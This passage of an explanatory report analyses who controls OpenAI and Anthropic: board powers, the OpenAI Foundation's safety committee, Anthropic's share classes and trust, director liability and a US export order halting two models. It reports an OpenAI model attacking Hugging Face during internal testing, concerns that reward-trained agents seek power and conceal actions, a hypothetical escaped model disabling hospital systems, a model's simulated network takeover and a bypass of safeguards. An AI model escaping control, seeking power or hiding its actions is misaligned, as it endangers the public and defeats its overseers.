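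The employees also had money at stake. They expected to sell some of their shares in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, which reportedly valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive the company's collapse. Toner has mentioned the sale as one motive among several, along with attachment to colleagues and fear of crossing Altman. Altman gave a more flattering explanation when an interviewer asked him in November 2026 about the 700 employees who had threatened to resign. He credited the shared mission that had brought them together, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). How much each motive mattered is unclear, but the threat would have worked whatever the mix.

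Signing the letter did not necessarily mean having confidence in Altman. Murati could have doubts about him and still prefer his return to the company's collapse. She had told the board about problems with his management before the dismissal, and in testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

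The directors made their position worse by telling almost nobody in advance. Toner said in 2024 that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them if he had found out. She may well be right, but the secrecy also meant that staff and investors heard about the decision before any case for it. The directors had prepared far less for resistance than for the vote, and they never made much of a case afterwards.

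### A breakdown in trust

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the independent review that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The review therefore confirmed the board's formal control, months after the directors had failed to keep Altman out.

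Outsiders cannot check WilmerHale's reasoning. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, the journalist Ronan Farrow explains that the firm delivered its findings orally and the public got only an 800-word press release. He notes that WilmerHale's reports on Enron and WorldCom ran to hundreds of pages.

Toner also describes a loss of trust. In December 2023 she said the directors had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, and accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her take Altman back (Fortune, 2023). The following May she gave examples of what she called years of withheld information and occasional lies. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports her saying that the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She added that Altman had not told them he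 owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had misinformed them about the company's few formal safety processes.

Given that last complaint, trust and safety are harder to separate than the review suggests, because directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot believe what the chief executive tells them about safety processes. But no shock prompted the vote, so although the episode is good evidence about the power to dismiss, it is poor evidence about how a board behaves after an AI incident.

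Three years later, Toner said on The Verge's *Decoder* podcast that of course she would vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She also argued that the world is in a bad position if its hopes depend on one person being trustworthy, and that more people should take part in these decisions.

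### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI's need for capital led to its next change of structure. Its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, also examined the plan. Neither needed an AI law to do so, because California supervises charitable assets held in the state and Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

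In 2025 OpenAI gave up its first plan and proposed a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. After months of negotiation, Bonta's office signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day.

The recapitalisation gave investors ordinary shares in place of capped profits. KPBS (2025) reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion at the time, and that Microsoft, employees and other investors got the rest. The foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, Class N, which gives it the right to choose the directors; a 26% stake would not normally be enough for control.

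The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main conditions, and Delaware secured very similar ones.

| Subject | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | The foundation alone appoints them, and it can remove them | This lasts only while the foundation holds its Class N stock, which its own board may choose to give up |
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, company directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests | The memorandum does not define safety and security issues precisely |
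| Halting a release | The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds | The foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but needs no consent |
| Changes to the structure | California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | The attorney general has time to object or sue, but no automatic veto |
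| Staff and access | The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides, but it has to ask first |

The memorandum describes the foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole" but does not use that word for its power to remove them, so someone else may also be able to remove a director. The foundation must also approve any new stock that carries a vote on directors, which would matter if OpenAI sold shares to the public.

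The campaign Not For Private Gain had opposed the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had (The Independent, *Who is Zico Kolter?*). The board set up the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations, with Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024). That September it became an oversight body without Altman, chaired by Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University (The Decoder).

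The attorneys general gained the most power in 2025. Before then, OpenAI's board could have abolished the committee without anyone's approval. Now California can take a dispute over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the state's written consent, so the change is more likely to last. The two officials had leverage because OpenAI wanted something from them, not because of an AI incident.

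### Who can stop a release

The Preparedness Framework lets Altman or his delegate release a model that stays below every danger threshold, but the committee has the formal authority to overrule them and stop the release.

It is harder to say what happens when the committee does nothing. The memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Inaction would block a major release if the contract requires the committee's agreement, but would allow it if the committee only has a right to object, in which case Altman makes the decision in practice. Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that OpenAI has disclosed neither the terms of this contract nor which decisions it covers. The campaign also points out that the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025, still did not reflect the committee's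 halting power in September 2026.

The committee oversees development as well as release, but the strongest measure named in the memorandum is halting a release. It is uncertain whether the committee could order the company to stop training a model or using it internally. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face arose from an internal evaluation, so a veto over release would not have prevented it.

### Musk's lawsuit and the two recorded delays

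In his lawsuit, Musk asked the court to unwind the recapitalisation and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In May 2026, the jury took less than two hours to reject the suit as filed too late, Bloomberg Law reported. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, saying she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026).

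The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026), so a higher court could still revive the case. The verdict did not change the foundation's powers.

The trial produced the only public evidence that the committee has used its authority. In his interview six months earlier, Kolter had refused to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had many other times asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said he had met no pushback.

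Kolter's account of the delays is better evidence than a record without delays would be, because it shows that the committee reads the papers early enough to affect a release. It also suggests that the committee has some informal influence, since a request for data can cause a delay without a veto. But the account does not show who would prevail if the company resisted. The company may have complied because it knew it would lose a dispute, or because the delays did it little harm. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing which models were delayed, for how long, and why.

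Both requests also came before the July incident. There is no public record of the committee formally halting a model since then, though OpenAI has held models back. In August, the company slowed development of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Its own framework required this step, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September, OpenAI withheld a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that decision, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The committee may have influenced either decision in private, but on the public evidence, management made both.

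### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center.

The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be a director of the foundation only, with a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board. Its announcement describes him as a current senior adviser at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and says he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He therefore kept his government post when he joined, but his recusal prevents him from evaluating OpenAI's models for the government while he oversees them for the foundation. Press accounts of his new position were not entirely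 accurate. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and OpenAI, and described his work for the federal center in the past tense.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) explained that he accepted because of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, which he put at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He stressed that these estimates were subjective. His first reason for alarm was that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research themselves, so that each improvement speeds up the next. His second was that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought recent incidents had shown that this second danger was more than theoretical.

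He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and he said his decision neither endorsed nor criticised the company's safety practices. He wanted outsiders to judge AI developers by verifiable behaviour and results.

OpenAI had to find another director for the foundation by late October 2026, regardless of the July incident. Delaware had already required the foundation to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board within a year of the recapitalisation, and with about seven weeks left it had only Kolter. The incidents may explain why OpenAI chose a specialist in loss of control, and they seem to have strengthened Christiano's own reasons for accepting.

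They also did not visibly enlarge the committee's powers. Christiano's expertise should make the existing powers easier to use. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee is now more likely to know which decision it wants, and so less likely to accept whatever management proposes.

### Directors who sit on both boards

A foundation that controls a company is a weak check if the same people run both. Before Christiano arrived, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

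The overlap helps keep the foundation's board informed, because directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is doing. A foundation board made up entirely of outsiders might know very little. The observer seats are meant to provide this knowledge without the divided loyalty. Kolter may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and must receive the information its directors get, but he has no vote there and no duty to its shareholders.

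The other safeguards vary in strength. The rule that company directors must consider only the mission on safety matters removes the conflict in law, but it is hard to prove what a director considered when voting. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides who counts as independent. Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on their duties, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide.

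The most concrete safeguard is having committee members who do not also sit on the company's board, but they are still a minority. Kolter's committee had four members in late 2025, and he was the only one not on the company's board. If the other three have stayed, Christiano's arrival means that two of the five members are not on that board. If the committee decides by majority, those two could not halt a release without persuading at least one director who also sits on the company's board.

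Time and staff may constrain the committee more than votes do. All its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. At the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He replied that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Under the memorandum, the foundation could demand staff from the company, and its view of what it needs would prevail. But most of the directors who would have to make that demand also sit on the company's board, which would have to meet it.

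The attorneys general can also put pressure on OpenAI over this from outside. On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the company, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental systems adequately, which OpenAI disputes. The case centres on the July incident, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. It is unclear whether Bonta is also relying on the memorandum. If he is, a court may have to decide what the duty to consider only the mission requires of directors while a model is still in testing.

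## Anthropic's founders, trust and public shareholders

OpenAI negotiated its current structure with two attorneys general over a period of months. Anthropic designed its own and wrote it into its charter, the document that creates a company and sets out the powers of its directors and shareholders. Under that charter, a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic chooses most of the directors, and seven founders can win almost every other shareholder vote. These votes would already be allocated if a serious incident occurred, although it is less clear how much some of them could decide.

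The details became public on 26 October 2026 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing an American company makes before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, and trading began two days later. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each when the offering closed on 20 November. These investors paid about $93.5 billion in total, but they cannot elect any directors unless the founders fall out with each other.

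### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A. Two of the other classes, T and F, have a single share each (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
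| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors, and the founders as individuals | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |

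Classes T and F count in different votes. On the seven-member board, the trust's four directors can outvote the other three, but if one defects, they lose 4 to 3. In a general shareholder vote, the trust has no vote. Even if every Class A share were voted against the founders' Class F share, the founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Selling more Class A shares would not change this, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1%.

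In practice the founders' margin is wider because they also own Class A shares. The holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares. Libnanews' *Anthropic* notes that each founder can vote these shares independently of the group's decision on Class F.

A majority of the seven founders normally directs the Class F share, so four people can decide a general vote at a company worth about $1.5 trillion. Wise points out that the seven do not include Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair, have one vote each, so they would need the support of two of the other five founders to form a majority.

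If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left, the other six are split three against three, and Class A holders favour a proposal by 60% to 40%. As percentages of all votes, Class F then splits 30.06 to 20.04 and Class A splits 29.94 to 19.96, so the proposal passes by 60 to 40. Public shareholders therefore have their main chance to decide a vote when the founders are split.

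The founders acquired this power shortly before the listing. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement. The listing explains this shift in formal control better than the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models two months earlier, since founders have an obvious reason to protect their position before selling shares to the public. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the structure could make it harder to carry out an unwanted merger or remove directors.

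Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. This would not affect the Class F share, so a founder could become much less wealthy and keep just as much say. Holding less equity reduces the temptation to put profit before safety, but it also means the founders would lose less money from a bad decision.

The strategic partners, by contrast, have a lot of money at stake but no general vote. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the prospectus included plans to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Such companies can still put pressure on Anthropic through the chips and computing power they supply.

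### What the trust can do

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that Anthropic first became a public benefit corporation and then added the trust. The trust initially chose only a minority of the directors, and its share of the board grew in stages. Anthropic said in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to balance profit and public benefit properly when their decisions could have consequences far beyond the company.

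The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in late October 2026. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. None of the four has made a career in technical AI safety research. Paul Christiano, a career technical AI safety researcher, was one of the first five trustees but left in 2024 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

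In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That criticism would be fair if the trustees had to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, but it matters less because the prospectus gives them the job of choosing directors who can judge that. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and change who sits on the board.

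The trustees' independence is harder to judge. Anthropic's founders helped select the first group. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people to oversee such weighty decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Because one holder, the trust, elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

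### Whether anyone can overrule the trust

Anthropic has always limited the trust's powers. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement. A paper discussed by Fortune (2026) identified this as a key difference from OpenAI's structure. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis by the website AI Lab Watch, quotes the old charter's thresholds. Investors could end the arrangement with the support of a set share of the founders' voting stock, half of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. They could also end it with 85% of all general votes, excluding the trust's.

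Preferred stock normally converts into common stock when a company lists, so rules of this kind had to change. Mowshowitz reads the new filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. That would explain why Anthropic created Class E, which gives employees votes but no money. The filing's cover page is compatible with his reading but does not confirm it. It says that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove a majority of directors, and that Class E votes on "certain limited matters". Popular AI describes those matters as specified protections, and Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. Neither outlet gives the size of the vote required, nor does Mowshowitz's list of conclusions. His claim is plausible, but it is his interpretation rather than an established term of the charter.

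If the old 85% rule applied to today's general votes, the founders would need another 34.9 points on top of their 50.1, or about 70% of the Class A vote, so they would have to persuade many outside investors. If they need only the employees' votes, they could act without any outside investor's support.

Under Delaware law, a board must normally propose a charter amendment before shareholders can vote on it, and a class of stock gets a separate vote on any amendment that would weaken its rights. The trust could therefore block an ordinary amendment weakening its rights, either through the directors it chose or by voting its own share. The founders and employees could avoid both obstacles only if the charter already said that their vote would end or reduce the trust's rights. Delaware law allows a company to include such a condition in the terms of a class of stock from the start.

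The trust is therefore secure against the public shareholders, but the founders and employees may be able to overrule it on any matter they care about enough to unite over.

### A dispute over the chief executive

Suppose an Anthropic model escapes during a test and shuts down a hospital's computers. The trustees decide that Dario Amodei ignored warnings, and they want a new chief executive. All seven founders want to keep him.

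The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the powers described in the prospectus work only through the directors the trustees elect and remove. Each of those directors owes duties to the company and has to decide for themselves whether replacing Amodei is right for it. If all four agree with the trustees, they can dismiss him by 4 votes to 3, assuming the charter does not require a larger majority.

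If one of the four refuses, the trust can remove that director and elect someone else. With four trustees in office and a simple majority rule, three of them would have to support this. The trust would be within its rights to remove a director in the middle of a crisis because of how she intends to vote, but this would look heavy-handed, and it would take time to find a respected person willing to replace her on those terms.

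The founders' 50.1% does little to protect Amodei's job at this stage, because shareholders do not elect the chief executive and the Class F share has no vote on the trust's directors. The share does help elect the other three directors. If Amodei holds one of those seats, the founders can keep him there, so he might lose his job as chief executive but remain on the board that supervises his successor.

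The founders would then try to overrule the trust, if Mowshowitz is right that they can do so with the employees' support. OpenAI's staff had no formal say in 2023 and had to threaten to leave to get the board's decision reversed. Anthropic's employees could perhaps overturn the trust's decision with a vote. They might also refuse, especially if some of them had written the warnings that Amodei ignored.

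Even without an override, the founders could threaten to resign and take much of the staff with them. Anthropic's directors would be better placed to resist than OpenAI's were. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before it listed, so it would not soon run out of money if investors withheld funding. Employees now hold shares with a market price, while the OpenAI staff were waiting for a single private sale that might have collapsed. The founders could also lose their own votes by leaving, because the Class F share ends if too few of them remain.

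But the directors would still need somebody to run the company. The founders include the people who built its research, and a rival could hire them within days. The computing suppliers might also take sides, as Microsoft did in 2023. The trust would probably win the vote on the chief executive if its four directors agreed. Whether the decision lasted beyond the following week would depend on how many senior researchers would work for the new chief executive, which the charter doesn't govern.

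### A dangerous release

It is less clear who can stop Amodei from releasing a model than who can dismiss him. Frazier is right that the prospectus does not require anyone to defer to the board. Delaware law partly fills this gap, because it puts a company's business under the direction of its board unless the charter says otherwise. Anthropic's board could therefore forbid a release by majority vote. The trust could not, nor could the founders by voting their Class F share, because shareholders do not vote on products.

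If a board may forbid a release but does not have to approve it, management makes the decision unless someone brings it to the directors. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They are well placed to ask for information. But Reuters' account of the committee mentions no power to block a release, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that power in writing.

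The charter does not transfer release decisions to anyone else when a model passes a danger threshold or causes an accident, although a contract of the kind Aghion and Bolton studied might. The founders' departure does transfer control. Everyone can observe that departure, so it leaves less room for dispute than a danger threshold would, but it is unrelated to how dangerous the models are.

### When the founders leave

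The Class F share lasts as long as at least three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC. With only three left, two people could direct 50.1% of the general vote. According to Libnanews, if the number stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. The share could therefore remain in place for about 18 months after most of the founders had left. Other events, such as the closure of Founder LLC, can also end it.

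The Class A holders would then decide general votes and choose the directors that the trust does not. Their influence over the board would grow slowly, because directors would serve three-year terms in three groups, with one group up for election each year. Such staggered boards were once a common defense against hostile takeovers, since a bidder who wins one election gets only a minority of the seats.

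The trust would keep its board majority, which has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that point. In the dispute over the chief executive, the four directors it chose could outvote the up to three chosen by outside investors, who might be angry about the fall in the share price and no more interested in safety than the founders had been. The trust would also no longer face a bloc of founders with half of the general vote, but because the terms on overruling it are missing, it is unclear what shareholders could do instead.

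Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust. KSL reports that if the Class T share passed to someone not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That is weaker protection than a trust, since the new holder could choose directors who have their own ideas about what benefits the public.

### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

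Other developers give their founders even more power over the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta through shares with extra voting power, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, so he can decide the election of every director. If Meta's board tried to remove him after an incident, he could replace the board. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held a little over half of the votes in 2025 through shares that carry ten votes each, although neither is chief executive. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also has two classes of voting stock, and its listing in June 2026 concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Anthropic's founders control a smaller majority, have to agree among themselves, and can fill only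 three of the seven board seats with their votes.

### What public shareholders gain

Buying Anthropic's stock gave public shareholders information and the right to sue over it, but little control over the company. A listed company must publish regular reports that describe the main risks to its business. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that pursuing its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed its next pretraining run.

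Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible. If he is right about the second point, Anthropic may find costly delays harder to defend, because investors who had been told plainly to expect them would have less reason to complain.

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus was misleading about something important, without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. To sue over the company's later statements, investors generally have to show intent or recklessness. Warning about a risk is not always a defence. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as something that might happen when it already had. A developer might face the same argument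 if it warned that its models "could" escape from a test when it knew that one already had.

These suits compensate investors for a fall in the share price. The hospital receives nothing from them, and investors have no claim if an incident harms many people but doesn't lower the share price. The suits also give executives a reason to be careful about what they say, which could lead them to tell the public about an incident sooner or to say less about safety in general.

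### Directors' liability for failing to watch

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. These suits are called Caremark claims, after a 1996 Delaware case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Delaware's Supreme Court later limited liability to directors who made no real effort to set up a system for reporting on risks, or who had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Plaintiffs have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and for years almost no plaintiffs managed to.

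*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave plaintiffs more hope. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

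In September 2021, Delaware judge Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. She found it plausible that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety and that the directors had ignored the warning of the first crash by treating it largely as a public relations problem. The ruling let the shareholders' suit continue but did not find anyone liable. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with safety experience.

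For an AI developer, the part about the first crash may matter more. An escape that harms nobody puts the directors on notice, and if they do nothing and a worse one follows, they will find it hard to claim that they could not have known. An incident can make directors more willing to use powers they already had, because leaving those powers unused becomes personally riskier.

Anthropic's directors have a stronger defense than Blue Bell's or Boeing's did because they have a safety and risk committee. A plaintiff could hardly claim that they made no effort, and would have to show that the committee received a serious warning and the board deliberately disregarded it. Shareholders can ask a Delaware company for internal records to find such evidence, but in 2025 the state limited this right mostly to formal documents such as board minutes and papers. Shareholders might therefore never see a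 warning that stayed in an engineer's messages.

The lack of AI law is another obstacle. Delaware judges are much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for accepting a business risk that turned out badly. In 2022 one dismissed a suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to get into its customers' systems, partly because the directors had not let the company break any law. A California law passed in 2025 makes this defence harder for AI companies by requiring the largest frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In most other respects, a dangerous decision about a model may be legal.

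Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose charter commits it to developing AI responsibly, which should help a plaintiff argue that safety is mission critical. But its status as a public benefit corporation also gives directors wide discretion in balancing the mission against profit. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could approve. Directors who read a warning, discussed it and released the model anyway would have a good defence.

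Only shareholders can enforce this duty, not the people Anthropic is supposed to benefit. At a listed company, they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offering price. Many investment funds own that much stock, but the hospital would have to buy it before the incident to have standing to claim that the directors had neglected the public.

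## The state's power to block a model or a supplier

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked two AI models that Anthropic had launched three days earlier. No American law gives the government a general power to license AI models, so the department used export controls, which it had previously applied mainly to the chips that run AI. The Pentagon was already using a different power against Anthropic. After refusing to buy the company's models on Anthropic's terms, it had barred its contractors from using them in military work.

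### Claude Mythos Preview and the June executive order

The export controls came two months after a sharp advance in AI hacking ability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published its own results within a week. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders and the test did not penalise setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would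 succeed against a well-defended target.

At this stage Anthropic still decided whether to release the model and who could use it. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences before similar tools became common.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, says the company had been working with officials on the government's new approach for ten weeks, so this work began about two weeks after the announcement. The result was an executive order of 2 June. Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models* says the order created a voluntary framework under which developers can offer the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

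The order explicitly avoids a licensing system. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes this to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who feared that the biggest developers would capture any such system and use it against smaller rivals. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

### From launch to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and met no objection. Mediafax's *Anthropic dezactivează cele mai noi modele de IA* reports that the next day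 Anthropic called for stricter federal oversight, including a power to block models that pose unacceptable risks.

On Thursday evening Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Within a day the matter had reached Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, according to Politico reporting summarised in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*.

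The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. Officials also said they could not reach Dario Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat, which a company spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to Anthropic said Amodei joined the discussions about 75 minutes after officials first tried him. He took part in three calls and argued that the officials had misunderstood the problem.

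The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, with financial penalties for violations. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### How a rule on foreign nationals became a shutdown for everyone

American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, known as a deemed export, much like sending it to that person's home country. The rule therefore covered a German customer in Berlin or Boston and a German engineer on Anthropic's staff.

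Anthropic says that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could comply only by switching the models off for all its customers. Identity checks at sign-up would not have fully solved the problem, because many businesses build Claude into their own software. An analysis in National Law Review points out that the restriction could apply to foreign employees who reached the model through such tools.

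By Anthropic's account, officials had demanded a general shutdown that afternoon. The government did not order one, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes, but the export rule had the same effect, and the government did not have to find a legal power to switch off a model for Americans. This effect depended on how Anthropic ran its service. A developer that could verify every user's nationality might have kept serving its American customers, so the same order could have much less effect next time.

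Unlike a veto over release, the order in Lutnick's letter also restricted use within the company, cutting off Anthropic's foreign staff from its own model. American staff could still use it, and nothing in the published terms stopped Anthropic from training a successor.

### Competing accounts of the cause

Nobody disputes that Amazon's report set off the order, but officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was and how Anthropic responded to the warning.

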